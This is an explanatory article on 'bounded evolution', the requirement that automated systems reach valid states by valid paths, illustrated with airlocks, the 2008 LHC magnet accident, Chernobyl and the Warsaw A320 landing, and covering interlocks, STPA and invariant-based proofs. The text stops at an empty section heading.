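# Bounded evolution: keeping automated systems safe along the whole path, not only at its end

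## What does it mean to reach valid states by valid paths?

Bounded evolution is the requirement that an automated system reach valid states by valid paths. The system must end up in the right state, and nothing forbidden may happen along the way. An automated system is a machine or program that changes its own state without a person choosing each step, such as an autopilot, a chemical plant under computer control or a robot arm. Engineers call the way that state changes over time "evolution".

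"Bounded evolution" is not an established term, but the idea behind it is old. Several fields developed it more or less independently: safety engineering, which designs plants and machines so that their failures do not hurt people; program verification, which proves mathematically that a program cannot do certain things; and control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measuring it and acting on it. These fields use different words for much the same things, so this section starts by defining the terms.

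### States, transitions and trajectories

The *state* of a system is everything you need to know about it at one moment to predict what it can do next, given its future inputs. A car's state includes at least its position and speed, because a parked car and a speeding car can occupy the same spot but will be in very different places a second later.

*Principles of Safe Autonomy* (Mitra, 2026), a course reader for engineering students, starts with a traffic light. The light has three states (green, yellow and red) and begins at green. It has three *transitions*, or steps from one state to another: green to yellow, yellow to red, and red to green. A *trajectory*, or path, is the sequence of states a system passes through, together with the transitions between them. Mitra calls this an "execution". The traffic light has essentially only one, which repeats green, yellow, red forever.

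A slightly richer example of his has one car following another along a straight road. The state consists of the two positions and the speed of the rear car. (The front car never changes speed in this model, so its speed is a fixed number and need not be part of the state.) At each time step the rear car brakes by a set amount if the front car is within range of its sensor and otherwise holds its speed, and then both cars move forward. A rule like this, which gives the next state from the present one, is the system's *dynamics*. Control engineers write it compactly, as Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, do:

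$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))$$

Here $x(k)$ is the state at step $k$, $u(k)$ is the control input at that step (how hard to brake, say), and $f$ is the rule. For a system that changes continuously, differential equations replace the step-by-step rule. Loeser (1998), who worked on safety proofs for physical systems, described such a system by its state variables and the equations for their "evolution through time".

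Mitra leaves the quantities in the two-car example as symbols, so the numbers here are only for illustration. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 metres per second and the front car at 10, they start 30 metres apart, the sensor reaches 25 metres, and braking slows the rear car by 2 metres per second each second. The gap at each second is then 30, 20, 12, 6, 2, 0, 0, 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 metres. The model doesn't represent crashes, so its equations keep the cars moving after the gap reaches zero. Anyone who looked only at the start and the end would find the cars 30 metres apart both times, with the rear one at rest by the end, and would miss the collision.

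Most systems also have more than one possible future. If the brakes may deliver anything between a weak and a strong deceleration, a single starting state leads to many trajectories, and a system is safe only if all of them are. Mitra therefore writes "never come within half a metre of the car in front" as a condition on every execution $\alpha$ and every step $k$ in it:

$$\alpha[k].x_2 - \alpha[k].x_1 > 0.5$$

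### Three requirements and an airlock

We can set three increasingly strict requirements for a system that has to get from one state to another. The *endpoint requirement* is that the final state be valid. The *state requirement* is that every state along the way also be valid. The *transition requirement* adds that every step, and the order of the steps, be valid. A state or step is valid if it meets the rules that somebody has set for the system. Mathematics can show whether a path obeys those rules, but it can't supply them.

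An airlock shows how the three differ. It is a chamber with two doors that lets people pass between spaces at different pressures, such as a spacecraft's cabin and the vacuum outside. The inner door starts open and the outer door closed, and by the end these positions should be reversed. Of the four possible combinations, only "both open" is invalid, because it connects the cabin directly to the vacuum.

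One route opens the outer door and then closes the inner one. Its start and end states are both valid, but the cabin loses its air in between. The endpoint requirement allows this route. The state requirement rules it out, but a check will detect the violation only if it happens while both doors are open. A controller that records the door positions once a second can miss two doors that are both open for half a second, so "every state on the way" has to include the states between readings.

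Another route closes the inner door and then immediately opens the outer one. At least one door is closed throughout, so a check of door positions finds nothing wrong. But the chamber is still full of air at cabin pressure. Ordinary atmospheric pressure pushes on a one-square-metre outer door with about 100,000 newtons, the weight of about ten tonnes. When the door opens, the air rushes out and carries away whatever is loose in the chamber. A minute later, the doors and the pressure are in the correct final state. The step from "both closed" to "outer open" was still invalid, because it is valid only once the pressures on the two sides of the outer door match. The correct route closes the inner door, lets the air out, and then opens the outer door.

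| Route | Valid end state | Valid door positions throughout | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open outer door, then close inner door | yes | no | no |
| Close inner door, open outer door at once | yes | yes | no |
| Close inner door, equalise pressure, open outer door | yes | yes | yes |

A *precondition* is a condition that must hold before a step may begin, and engineers treat it as something to check each time. In a software design principle on safe transitions, NASA warns that merely assuming such conditions hold can lead to hazardous situations. An *interlock* is a device or rule that blocks a transition until the stated conditions hold. On an airlock, it might be a latch that keeps the outer door shut while a gauge shows a pressure difference.

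A full description of the state must include the pressure in the chamber as well as the two door positions, because what happens when the outer door opens depends on that pressure. Once the pressure is included, "outer door open, chamber at cabin pressure" is an invalid state, and the state requirement alone rules out the hasty route. Many rules that seem to be about transitions are really about states that someone has described in too little detail.

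Some faults, however, can't be found by checking states one at a time. If a faulty traffic light jumps from green directly to red, both states are valid, so checking each colour separately won't reveal the missing yellow. Similarly, the airlock passes through the same pressures whether it releases its air slowly or suddenly, but a sudden release may injure someone or break equipment. An unsigned web note on software, *safety property*, gives a similar example of a regulator that may change the temperature by at most two degrees per step. Though a modest source, the note makes a useful distinction between conditions on each state, conditions on how one state may follow another, and conditions on longer stretches of the path.

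Mitra defines a safety requirement at the middle level, as one that forbids certain bad states at any point of any execution. Yet one of the driving-safety requirements he lists is that a car entering an intersection should leave it within 20 seconds. Checking this takes a clock that starts when the car enters, because the car's position and speed at a single moment don't show how long it has been there. A designer can always turn a rule about the path into a rule about the state by adding information to the state, such as this clock or the previous colour of the light. Whether to do that is partly a matter of convenience, and the distinction between valid states and valid transitions always depends on what the designer counts as the state.

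A system can stay in valid states and make only valid transitions without ever reaching its goal. An airlock with both doors welded shut does this, but no one can pass through it. A useful machine has to stay safe along the way and also reach its goal.

### The two-part condition

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a compact statement of the whole requirement. Sakharov is a physicist at Manhattan University and CERN, and his preprint, dated November 2026, concerns the Large Hadron Collider, where two acceptable configurations of the machine may have no acceptable way between them. He writes $X(t)$ for the state of the facility at time $t$, $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ for the safe domain, and $\Gamma_{\text{op}}$ for the trajectory that the facility follows between times $t_1$ and $t_2$. Safe operation then requires both

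$$X(t) \in \Omega_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for all } t \in [t_1, t_2]$$

and

$$\Gamma_{\text{op}} \in \mathcal{G}_{\text{adm}}$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\text{adm}}$ is the class of admissible trajectories. In words: the state stays in the safe domain at all times, and the path as a whole is of a permitted kind. Sakharov puts the difference as one between *where* the facility may operate and *how* it may move. The rules that make a trajectory admissible can include limits on rates of change, the prescribed sequence of operations, the state of the interlocks, and a list of permitted switches from one configuration to another.

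For the airlock, the safe domain contains the states in which at least one door is closed and no open door has a pressure difference across it. A trajectory is admissible if it stays in this domain and releases the air slowly enough.

As written, the condition is redundant. Sakharov defines an admissible trajectory as one that remains in the safe domain and satisfies the other constraints, so any path that meets the second part of the condition has already met the first. Letting $\mathcal{G}_{\text{adm}}$ contain only the rules about rates, order and switching could remove the redundancy. Keeping the two parts separate is still useful in practice because they require different checks. A monitor needs only the present state to test whether that state lies in the safe domain. It needs at least two readings or a rate sensor to test a rate, and some record of earlier operations to test their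 order.

Sakharov uses "safe" in the engineering sense, meaning that somebody has brought the risk under control to the applicable standard, though some hazard may remain. In his account, a state is safe only if the credible failures that could begin from it are improbable enough, are stopped by protective barriers, or have consequences within what the standard allows. This is more demanding than membership in what control theorists call the *constraint set*, the states that are not failures in themselves, because a state in that set can already be heading toward failure.

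Sakharov's claimed contribution is to treat an entire scientific facility, including its magnets, beams, ventilation and people, as one state moving along one path. He does not claim to have invented operating limits, and he describes the notation as schematic. The preprint's condition is useful as a definition, but the preprint does not explain how to compute the safe domain of a real machine or keep the machine inside it.

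Control theorists already used "valid" to describe whole paths. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) considers a vehicle that follows its intended trajectory for a while and then switches to a backup trajectory. The combined path is "valid" if it is safe from now until the end of the backup's time horizon. The paper proves that a valid path is safe for all future time, because the backup controller can keep the vehicle within a known region after that. This definition applies the state requirement to the whole path before the vehicle travels it.

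### The name and its neighbours

"Bounded evolution" has no settled definition in the safety literature and no agreed origin. From here on, it means Sakharov's two-part condition. The phrase and similar ones occur elsewhere, mostly with other meanings, and some are close enough to cause confusion.

In stability theory, the part of control theory that studies whether a system settles down or runs away, a signal is bounded if it stays within some finite limit, whether or not that limit is acceptable. A car that forever weaves three metres to either side of its lane has a bounded position, even though it keeps entering other lanes. A car can also wander within its lane indefinitely, breaking no rule, without ever settling on the centre line. Milios and colleagues distinguish these ideas. They start with a system that only satisfies its constraints. They then define a "bounded and converging"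 system, which stays as near its target as one likes if it starts near enough, and which approaches the target over time. Their strictest grade, uniform asymptotic stability, requires the same closeness from any later moment too, so a system that has reached the target must stay there.

*Bounded Local Generator Classes for Deterministic State Evolution* (2026) is closer in wording. It proves that no coordinate of the state ever exceeds 1 in size if the system starts within that limit and every transition has a prescribed form. The proof does depend on the transitions, and the paper warns that restoring saved data or migrating to another system needs its own proof. But the result only limits the size of the state's values, which can still be wrong within that limit.

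An older paper with a similar title, *Bounded Input Bounded Predefined Control Bounded Output*, is closer to this idea. It proposes preventing accidents by confining a system's control to a permitted range. It lists plane crashes and Chernobyl among the possible applications, but these examples are not evidence that the method works.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), a study of programs that learn to play video games, uses a different concept, "bounded safety", which it takes from Giacobbe and colleagues. A path has bounded safety if every state on it is safe for the next $n$ steps. The bound is on how far ahead safety is checked, so step $n+1$ may still be unsafe.

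The word "evolution" is also misleading here, because most people associate it with Darwin. In research on culture, *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) uses "bounded evolution" for cases where the abilities to pass on, retain or modify traits are limited or absent, so that a population explores only a narrow range of traits, as may be true of ape cultures. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) defines the opposite concept for dynamical systems. A system counts as unbounded only if it does not repeat itself within its expected Poincaré time, roughly the time in which one would expect it to return to an earlier state. A working traffic light does not meet this definition because it repeats after three steps, but the repetition does not make it less safe.

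Bounded evolution is a requirement on the path a system takes through its states, and even a robot arm whose program never changes has such a path. In evolutionary computation, the design itself changes, as programs vary designs and keep the better ones. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes methods that restrict which variants a search may produce or retain. One of them, SEVerA, admits a candidate program to further learning only if it satisfies formally specified properties. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) also concerns systems that improve themselves. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines a self-evolving strategy as a transformation that takes an agent system to a new state, so one could also ask whether each version of the agent system and each revision is valid.

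## Why do engineers restrict how a plant moves between safe states?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre particle accelerator near Geneva, can be safe both with beams in its ring and with the ring empty. Much of the danger lies in moving between these states. At the design settings, each beam stores about 362 megajoules, roughly the energy of 87 kilograms of TNT. Operators end a run by steering the beam out of the ring and into a block that absorbs it. A beam that veered into the magnets would also leave the ring empty, but it would wreck part of the machine. Sakharov makes the general point that the amount of stored energy alone doesn't determine how bad a failure will be. The damage also depends on how fast the energy is released and what it goes into, and a list of permitted states covers neither.

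### Interlocks, sequences and limits

Some steps are harmless in one state of the plant and lethal in another. Interlocks, like the latch on the airlock's outer door, block those steps in the dangerous state. The LHC has interlocks between its access system and the accelerator because someone opening a tunnel door may not know what state the beam is in.

A *permissive* is a signal that must be present before a step can begin, so the plant stays where it is unless there is positive evidence that moving is safe. This matters most when a sensor breaks. Liquid helium cools the LHC's magnets, and a leak can displace the oxygen in the tunnel. If the access system reacted only to alarms, it would let people in after an oxygen sensor had died, since a dead sensor raises no alarm. Sakharov gives a schematic rule that closes this gap:

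$$\left[C_j < C_j^{\text{th}}\right] \ \text{or} \ \left[\chi_j = 0\right] \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{entry restricted}$$

Here $C_j$ is the oxygen concentration at sensor $j$, $C_j^{\text{th}}$ is the alarm threshold, and $\chi_j$ is 1 if the sensor is working and 0 if it isn't. However long ago a leak happened, people may return only once the air is breathable, no alarm is active, every required sensor works and the ventilation has passed its own check.

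Engineers prescribe sequences so that protection is in place before the hazard it guards against. After maintenance at the LHC, staff may restore basic services first, then verify the safety systems, then bring up the detectors and magnets, and only later allow a beam. A furnace controller that blows out leftover gas before it permits a spark works the same way. A sequence can also include waiting. Parts near the beam stay radioactive after a run, so technicians receive a smaller dose for the same repair if they let the radioactivity decay first.

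Limits on rates of change prevent a plant from changing faster than its equipment or its staff can respond. The current in the LHC's main magnets normally rises by 10 amperes per second, which means that a climb from zero to 9,000 amperes takes 15 minutes. For people working underground, Sakharov writes the requirement as

$$\tau_{\text{det}} + \tau_{\text{alarm}} + \tau_{\text{evac}} < \tau_{\text{avail}}$$

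Detecting a leak, raising the alarm and getting everyone out must take less time than the air takes to become dangerous. Nobody can control how fast helium leaks, so if a credible leak could make the air dangerous before everyone gets out, the only option is to keep people out of the area from the start.

Staged commissioning means starting a new or modified plant at low energy and raising the level only after the protective systems have worked at the level below. Without it, operators might discover at full power that the protection doesn't work. The LHC's planned upgrade will store about 700 megajoules per beam, nearly twice the original figure, but its components will be no more resistant to damage. According to Sakharov, commissioning provides evidence about which states are safe but doesn't make more states safe, and the evidence no longer applies to any part that somebody later modifies.

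NASA's software design principle *Safe Transitions* is a written rule of this kind. Its main example is a system with a test mode and a launch mode. Switching to launch mode may enable commands that power up transmitters, fire pyrotechnic devices and deploy mechanisms. If switching back to test mode doesn't fully disable all those commands, the system can still execute one by accident and injure somebody while the mode indicator reads "test".

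NASA recommends that developers list the required state of every part of the system at each transition and verify each one. They can command a part into its required state or, where that is unsafe or impractical, confirm the state by another measurement, such as the pressure downstream of a valve. A transition into a hazardous state may also need a checkpoint where a person must intervene before the system can proceed.

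Such a list covers only the situations its writers thought of. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had a backup for the equipment that received commands from Earth. According to NASA, nobody had verified before launch that the lander could switch to the backup after landing if the primary had failed during the descent. Testing each phase with all equipment working at the start would not reveal a fault that carries over from the previous one.

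### One state for the whole collider

Sakharov applies the same kind of checking to the LHC as a whole, whose state he writes as one long list. The entries include the energy in the beam, the current and energy in the magnets, temperature, pressure, oxygen concentration, radiation dose rate, high voltage, the access status of the tunnels and the configuration of the detectors. It would be convenient to give each subsystem to a separate team with its own limits and to call the facility safe whenever every team is satisfied. He rejects this as a general rule in his equation 509, which in shortened notation is:

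$$\Omega_{\text{safe}} \neq \Omega_1 \times \Omega_2 \times \dots \times \Omega_6$$

The right-hand side is a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of one safe state from each of the six subsystems (beam, magnets, cryogenics, detectors, environment and access). If the two sides were equal, any safe state of one subsystem, such as the magnets, could go with any safe state of another, such as the beam.

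Separate limits on each variable cannot always match the set of safe states, even with only two variables. Suppose that the air in a tunnel is either breathable or low in oxygen, and that the tunnel is either empty or occupied. Bad air is tolerable in an empty tunnel while the fans clear it, so the only unsafe combination is low oxygen with people inside. The other three are safe. Separate limits allow every combination of the values they permit for each variable, so they can allow zero, one, two or four combinations, but not three. They must therefore either allow the fatal combination or forbid a harmless one. The airlock's doors have the same structure, since three of the four combinations of door positions are valid.

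The problem also arises in ordinary maintenance. One team may restore an electrical supply, correctly as far as its own job goes, while another team is working on equipment that is safe to work on only with the supply off.

Sakharov offers Equation 509 as part of a conceptual account, not as a theorem, in a single-author preprint. He notes that some simplified or decoupled systems do split into separate parts. The tunnel example proves only that separate limits *can* fail. Engineers have to find out which couplings matter in a given plant.

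### The accident of 19 September 2008

CERN discovered one set of couplings through a failure on 19 September 2008, while its staff were testing the magnet circuits in one of the LHC's eight sectors with no beam in the machine. According to a reconstruction published a month later (CERN, 2008), the current was rising at the usual 10 amperes per second. At about 9,000 amperes, a connection, which should have had almost no resistance, between two magnets developed one volt in less than a second. This produced nine kilowatts of heat in a part that normally sits within two degrees of absolute zero.

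The power supply tripped and a switch began to drain the current, as the designers intended. But within a second, an electric arc had punctured the helium enclosure. Helium rushed into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. Relief discs opened but couldn't let it out fast enough, and the pressure pushed some magnets hard enough to break their anchors in the concrete floor. Sakharov puts the total release at about six tonnes of helium, two of which entered the tunnel in roughly the first two minutes. According to CERN, no one was at risk.

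*Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (CERN, 2008) reports that the laboratory planned to remove 53 magnets for cleaning or repair and expected to power the sector again at the end of June 2009, nine months after the accident. An electrical arc had destroyed the faulty connection, so the precise origin of the fault "will always remain speculative", although engineers reproduced similar defects in the laboratory by deliberately assembling connections badly.

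This accident supports the argument about coupling better than it supports restrictions on paths. An electrical fault caused a helium leak, the leak raised the pressure, and the pressure moved magnets, which let more helium escape. But the current had been rising at the prescribed rate, so the rules of the day allowed the path. Those rules did not cover abnormal resistance in the machine's connections, and the machine had no dedicated system for detecting it, so no interlock could act on it.

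The relief discs opened, but their designers had assumed a smaller leak, so CERN's statement that the safety systems had performed as expected is less reassuring than it sounds. CERN planned to monitor the connections with about 2,000 electronic crates and 160 kilometres of cable, which would make it possible to stop a dangerous path early. It also planned to enlarge the relief openings 40-fold, enough for twice the flow of 2008, to limit the damage if a dangerous path was not stopped.

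### Chernobyl: the same power by a worse route

On 26 April 1986, a test at about 200 megawatts of thermal power ended in the destruction of reactor 4 at Chernobyl. This power level was a small fraction of the reactor's capacity, but the reactor had reached it by an unsafe path.

The fuel in a working reactor produces xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so holds back the chain reaction. At steady high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, xenon keeps forming for hours and builds up. The Chernobyl reactor had run at half power for about 11 hours before its power fell abruptly to 30 megawatts. The test plan called for 700. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, xenon was one of the reasons the operators could not get back to that level. To compensate, they withdrew many of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons.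 The reactor steadied at about 200 megawatts, and they decided to run the test at that power.

INSAG-7, a report from the early 1990s by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is the fullest official account and explains why the missing rods mattered so much. In this type of reactor, steam bubbles in the cooling water speed up the chain reaction. With few rods in the core, this effect became much stronger, so that more power made more steam, which made more power. The withdrawn rods also could not stop the reaction quickly, because they needed 18 seconds to go in fully. A design flaw meant that they could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core, so the emergency shutdown may have been the final trigger for the accident.

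The power reading could also have been 200 megawatts during an ordinary start-up. But the IAEA group notes that a reactor is much simpler to control when it starts up free of xenon than when xenon has poisoned it unevenly, and that the operators had little or no experience with an unevenly poisoned reactor.

Hardly anything prevented the reactor from taking this route. In 1986 the same group had reported that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. INSAG-7 corrects this, saying that no such rule existed, though it should have. The rules did require the operators to keep a margin equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core, and later calculations put the margin just before the test at eight. But the designers had not connected this margin to the automatic protection system, and the computer that calculated it stood 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15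 minutes. Nuclear Engineering International concludes that the operators would not have known the figure. The flaw in the rods had been discovered in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation announced restrictions on withdrawing rods completely but never imposed them.

The operators wouldn't have needed to know the reactor's history if they'd had a complete description of its state at the moment of the test, including the xenon, the rods and the water. But they couldn't see the full state, and had to rely on a power reading and their experience. A rule about the path, such as abandoning the test if the power collapsed, would have protected them even without a xenon measurement. Engineers often restrict paths because it is easier to control how a plant reaches a state than to measure everything about the plant once it gets there.

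The IAEA group states that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, and calls the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995), the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the group's account as inaccurate. He had first-hand knowledge and also a stake in the verdict.

### Safety as a control problem

Traditional hazard analysis concentrates on components that might break. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions among components that are all working. She therefore treats safety as a control problem. People, software and machines give commands to a process and receive feedback from it, and the system is safe if those commands keep the process within its constraints.

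System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this view into a procedure. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, diagram who or what controls what, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. In the third step, the analyst checks every command against four possibilities. The examples here use reverse thrust, which slows an airliner after landing.

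| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Reverse thrust never engages after landing |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Reverse thrust engages in flight |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Reverse thrust engages halfway down the runway |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Reverse thrust disengages while the aircraft is still moving fast |

The last two rows concern timing, order and duration, so they cover cases where the right command still causes an accident. Even in the second row, the hazard depends on the situation. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that shifts a moving car into park. Reversing that description gives the rule for an interlock, which blocks the shift into park unless the car has stopped.

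Interlocks can cause accidents too. Thomas (2018) describes the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. To keep braking devices from operating in the air, the software relied on evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels skimmed over the wet runway without spinning up. The wheel brakes stayed off for four seconds and reverse thrust for nine. By then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 suffered serious injuries.

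The software worked as its designers intended, but their safeguard against the failure in the table's second row caused an accident of the kind in the third. Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons, which makes a wrongly blocked brake less likely but also weakens the evidence that the aircraft has landed. Any interlock involves this kind of trade-off unless there is a better way to sense the condition.

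Designers also have to decide where on a path to put an interlock. *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models* (Neogi, 2002), a thesis supervised by Leveson, describes a method that starts from a hazardous state and works backwards through the states that could lead to it. The method looks for a "critical" state, from which one step leads to low risk but some other route ends in the hazard. The designer then removes transitions, while keeping all the states, until no route leads to the hazard. Neogi demonstrated the method on a model of an aircraft altitude switch. It can only find routes that the model contains. For example, a model of the LHC that left out the electrical resistance of its connections would not have contained the route to the 2008 accident.

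### Drift towards the boundary

These devices protect a plant only while people leave them in place. At Chernobyl, operators could bypass automatic shutdown signals by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and under some circumstances the procedures allowed it. The emergency core cooling system stayed off for the whole 11 hours at half power. The IAEA group doesn't think this affected the accident, but it saw the long outage as a sign that people took such protections lightly.

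Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that this kind of erosion is normal. He pictures an organisation as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push it away from economic failure and workers push it away from unacceptable workload, so both push it towards unsafe operation. Hazardous plants usually have several layers of defence, and breaching one has no visible effect, so people get no warning as the layers wear away. How much one department can safely cut therefore depends on what others have already cut.

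His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedule and docking procedure each made sense to the people responsible, but together they created the conditions for the accident. On this view, blaming the person who made the last mistake explains little, because some other ordinary variation would probably have set off the accident later.

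Rasmussen relies heavily on disasters, including Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Such cases can show that drift happens, but not how many organisations face the same pressures and stay well inside the boundary. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports simulations that reproduce the behaviour he described. Because the simulations implement his model, they show that the idea is coherent, but real organisations might still behave differently.

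Rasmussen expects people to use up a wider safety margin, as drivers may do when their cars get anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people learn how to cope near it. He is also sceptical of prescribing work step by step. Workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants do so as a way of striking.

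The IAEA group drew nearly the opposite lesson from Chernobyl, that staff should follow test procedures strictly and stop if the procedures turn out not to work. Both positions are reasonable, but for different kinds of work. A visible boundary is enough when there are many safe ways to do a job, but when only one order of steps is safe, as in an airlock, it makes sense to enforce that order, preferably with hardware. The operators at Chernobyl could not have used the boundary as a guide because they couldn't see it.

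Engineers have also tried to make the erosion of controls easier to detect. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* includes the degradation of controls over time in STPA. Sakharov wants staff to re-test protective systems after any work that might have affected them, and to investigate near misses even when nothing broke. When an interlock keeps tripping for no apparent reason, staff with a schedule to keep can be tempted to loosen it. Sakharov allows them to improve its sensors or diagnostics, but not to loosen it until they have shown that the plant remains protected.

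## How is it proved that a system never leaves its valid states?

An interlock blocks one dangerous step, but knowing that a system never enters an invalid state requires accounting for every sequence of steps it could take, and there may be infinitely many. One failed test shows that a system is unsafe, but passing tests don't rule out failures in runs that nobody tried. Even a machine with no randomness and a finite number of states can be too big to test fully, such as Mitra's example of one with $10^{50}$ states. At a billion states a second, a computer would need far longer than the age of the universe to visit them all.

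In 1967 Robert Floyd attached a statement to each point of a program's flowchart, such as "the total is not negative here". If every step leads from a true statement to another true statement, each statement holds whenever the program reaches it. Tony Hoare turned this idea into a set of logical rules in 1969. His rule for loops matters most here. If a statement is true before a loop begins, and a pass through the loop never makes it false, it is still true when the loop ends, however many passes there were.

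### The proof rule

The same reasoning works for any system that moves in steps. An *invariant* is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Mitra treats it as a set $I$, which contains all the states in which the statement is true. Let $Q_0$ be the set of possible starting states, $U$ the set of unsafe states, and $\text{Post}(I)$ the set of states that the system can reach in one step from anywhere in $I$. The system is safe if

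$$Q_0 \subseteq I, \qquad \text{Post}(I) \subseteq I, \qquad I \cap U = \emptyset$$

These conditions mean that the statement holds at the start, every possible step preserves it, and no unsafe state satisfies it. The proof is by mathematical induction. The system begins inside $I$, and if it is inside $I$ after some number of steps, the second condition keeps it there for one more. It therefore never leaves $I$, which contains no unsafe states. This lets an engineer reason about a single step and draw a conclusion about paths of any length.

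A statement that meets the first two conditions is always an invariant, and is called an *inductive invariant*. Many invariants are not inductive, and this causes most of the difficulty in these proofs.

### A tank that never overflows

Suppose a tank must never hold more than 10 units of water. It starts at level 0 with its valve open. At each step, an open valve adds 2 units and a closed valve adds nothing. A controller then sets the valve for the next step, opening it if the level is at most 8 and closing it otherwise.

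The tank passes through (0, open), (2, open), (4, open), (6, open) and (8, open). The next step brings the level to 10, so the controller closes the valve, and the tank stays at (10, closed) forever. "The level is at most 10" is therefore an invariant.

The proof rule still fails for the statement "the level is at most 10". The statement holds at the start, but the second condition covers every state in which the level is at most 10, including (10, open). From there, the valve adds 2 units and the level becomes 12. The tank can never be in (10, open), because the controller always closes the valve at 10, but the statement doesn't include that fact, so the proof can't use it.

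The remedy is to add the missing fact:

> The level is at most 10, and if the valve is open, the level is at most 8.

The proof shows that the level in the tank is always at most 10, and that the valve is open only when the level is at most 8. Both conditions hold at the start, when the level is 0. If the valve is open, the level is at most 8, so adding 2 units brings it to at most 10. If the valve is closed, the level doesn't change, so it is still at most 10. The controller then opens the valve only if the new level is at most 8, so both conditions hold after every step and the tank never overflows.

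Both halves are necessary. Every step preserves the second half on its own, but it allows a closed tank with 50 units in it.

The proof needs a smaller set of states than the safety rule allows. There are 12 combinations of valve position and even-numbered level from 0 to 10. The safety rule allows all 12, the inductive invariant allows 11, and the tank visits six. An inductive invariant may include states that the system never visits, so the engineer doesn't have to work out exactly which ones it does visit. It can't include a state like (10, open), which breaks no rule but leads directly to a violation. Continuously moving systems also have such states. For example, a car may still be on the road but going too fast to stop.

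### Finding the invariant

People often find inductive invariants by hand, much as in the tank example. They try the safety rule as the invariant, look for a state from which one step breaks it, ask why the system can't be in that state, and add the reason to the invariant.

Mitra applies a similar method to a car approaching a stationary one. He adds a timer to the model that counts the seconds of braking, and then gives an invariant that every step preserves:

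$$\text{timer} + \frac{v}{a} \leq \frac{v_0}{a}$$

Here $v_0$ is the car's initial speed, $v$ its present speed and $a$ the speed it loses each second. Each second of braking adds 1 to the timer and subtracts 1 from $v/a$, so braking lasts at most $v_0/a$ seconds. The car covers at most $v_0^2/a$ in that time, so a sensor with a longer range prevents the collision. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second and losing 2 metres per second each second, the formula requires a range of more than 200 metres, although the car in the model stops within 90. The bound is crude, but it gives the designer a definite requirement for the sensor.

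Hand proofs can also be wrong. Another of Mitra's examples is a car that steers towards the centre of its lane. "The car is in its lane" is not inductive, because a car in its lane may be pointing out of it, so he adds the condition that the car never points away from the centre line. But his proof that every step preserves this condition has a gap. The controller sets each new heading from the car's previous position, so a car 0.1 metres left of centre and pointing sharply right could finish the step 0.9 metres right of centre and still be pointing right. Mitra misses this case because he compares the new heading with the old position. The car in the model does stay in its lane, because it starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and nothing disturbs it.

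In *model checking*, a program starts from the initial state, visits every state that the model can reach, and checks each against the rule, so nobody has to find an invariant first. For the tank, it visits six states and stops. If it finds a violation, it can print the path that led there. If it finds none, the states it visited form the smallest inductive invariant.

A model can have too many states to check one by one. Going from three computers to five in a model of a network can make the search intractably large, and a counter that only goes up can make it infinite (Helwer, 2026, *The changing role of finite-state model checking*). *Symbolic* model checkers handle far larger models by reasoning with logical formulas instead. Helwer considers the one-by-one method technically obsolete since the mid-1990s, but programmers still use it because they can understand it. With a symbolic checker,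 a small change to a formula can make a check that took under a second run out of time.

Engineers can also write a proof in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the *kernel* checks each logical step. People used to write most of these proofs, with some automated help, but language models now write many of them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. Checkers, including Lean's, have bugs too, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that versions of Lean's kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

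A language model still has to work out what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to rediscover 21 known bugs. The model attempted informal proofs that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the invariants and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. The difference probably overstates the value of having an invariant, because the researchers already knew about the bugs, and an invariant that a bug violates also gives a hint about where to look.

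### Cheaper proofs in 2026

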